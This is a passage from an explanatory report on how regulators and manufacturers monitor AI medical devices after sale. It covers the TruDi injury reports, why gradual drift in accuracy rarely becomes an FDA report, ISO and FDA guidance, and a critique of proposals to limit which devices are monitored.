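The February 2026 Reuters investigation shows how little individual reports can establish. TruDi, the surgical navigation system described earlier, had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer added AI in 2021. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to reports to the FDA. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

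Integra LifeSciences, which owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong. The two stroke patients are suing Acclarent, an Integra subsidiary, which denies their claims. Reuters could not verify the claims.

The FDA received eight reports in about three years before AI was added to TruDi and at least 100 in about four years afterwards, so the yearly number rose roughly ninefold. But if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Publicity about AI could also have made surgeons more likely to report. To find out what caused the rise, investigators would need the number of operations and recordings of what the system displayed, which a count of reports doesn't provide.

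The regulator may also lack people to look into such cases. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep pace with AI devices after losing key staff. A government spokesperson said it was looking to increase its capacity.

### Why drift rarely becomes a report

The FDA's reporting system is built around individual events. An electronic report must include information about the patient, the event, the device and the person who first reported it. That works for a pump that stopped one night but works poorly for drift, because there may be no particular event to report.

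The definition of a malfunction causes a similar problem. US rules define it as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its scan reader catches 90% of bleeds. Ten misses in 100 bleeds are consistent with that claim. If the true rate falls to 80%, a hospital sees more misses, but each looks like one the specification allows. A manufacturer that never calculates the rate may have no clear malfunction to report.

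Under EU device law, an "incident" includes any deterioration in a device's performance, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023). Drift could therefore count even if nobody has been hurt. But someone still has to measure the deterioration, and the 15-day limit applies only to *serious* incidents, which are defined by how bad the actual or potential health outcome is.

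Even when drift does harm, the harm in each case may be too small to report. If the veterans' risk algorithm wrongly flags a patient, the patient may get an unnecessary phone call from a nurse, but that isn't a serious injury.

Reports may also be hard for outsiders to find. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, says the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme kept many adverse events out of public view until 2019.

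### What standards and regulators ask manufacturers to plan

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under the standard ISO 14971. A technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2025), explains how to apply it to machine learning. The final draft covers risks from data management, bias, training and testing, as well as the possibility that a model may need retraining after a period of use. One clause covers the period after production, when the manufacturer has to collect, review and act on information. Voting on the draft ended in November 2025. The specification is guidance and doesn't change the requirements of ISO 14971, so it doesn't create a new legal deadline for manufacturers to meet or regulators to enforce.

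A useful plan for the child's pump would add the missing numbers. The manufacturer might compare overnight glucose across all its pumps every week, separately for each age group. A named engineer would have to review any unusual rise within one working day and would have the authority to switch every pump to the fixed schedule. The plan should also require the pump to keep its readings and doses long enough for an investigation.

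The FDA has not finished its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. It published a draft in January 2025, and on 1 October 2026 it listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI.

The FDA can already order some manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device after sale, under Section 522 of the US food and drug law. But Coleman and Pencina note that the agency describes this authority as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand this monitoring much.

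### How much monitoring to require

One argument for stricter duties is that no single user can recognise some faults. Suppose dangerous low glucose normally occurs on one night in 200 for each child, or about 50 times a night among the 10,000 pump users, and the fault adds ten more cases a night. A parent whose child has one bad night can't tell whether the fault caused it. But the manufacturer would see about 420 cases in a week instead of 350, while chance alone usually moves the weekly total by less than 40. If regulators required a weekly check, the company would probably notice within a week or two, without waiting for a parent to suspect the pump.

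Coleman and Pencina argue that broad duties could also do harm, because the extra costs could delay lifesaving devices and could be easier for large hospitals to absorb than for small ones. They would limit special monitoring to AI devices that are unpredictable and pose at least a medium risk to patients. Some of these devices would be put through their original tests again, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable. Others would have their errors recorded during use, and hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a registry that could alert the manufacturer and the FDA.

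The registry is a good idea, because one hospital may have too few cases to notice a problem. The limits on which devices get monitored are less convincing. Coleman and Pencina define unpredictability as giving different outputs for identical inputs. The pump's network always gives the same dose for the same readings, so it would count as predictable even if its doses stopped suiting the child as the child grew. The breast-screening system that recalled too many women hadn't changed either. Repeating the original tests on an unchanged model would give the original results, however much the patients or scanners had changed. Risk to the patient would be a better basis for deciding which devices to monitor.

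Their objection about cost is stronger if every hospital has to build its own monitor. The review by Naveed and colleagues found that few monitoring methods have been tried in live systems, so a rule that prescribed one method could make hospitals pay for one that doesn't work. A regulator could instead require the manufacturer to measure accuracy at stated intervals and let it choose the method. A pump company that already receives its users' readings could do this fairly cheaply. A company whose software runs inside hospitals would need the hospitals' data and confirmed diagnoses, which cost more to obtain.

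Coleman and Pencina prefer a voluntary scheme, and expect manufacturers to join because undetected failures can lead to lawsuits and a damaged reputation. But reporting deadlines give manufacturers a reason not to join. A manufacturer that looks for faults will find more of them and have to report them within days, while a competitor that doesn't look has nothing to report. US rules slightly reduce this disincentive, since a report doesn't count as an admission that the device caused harm. A required check would remove most of the advantage of not looking, because competitors would have to look too.
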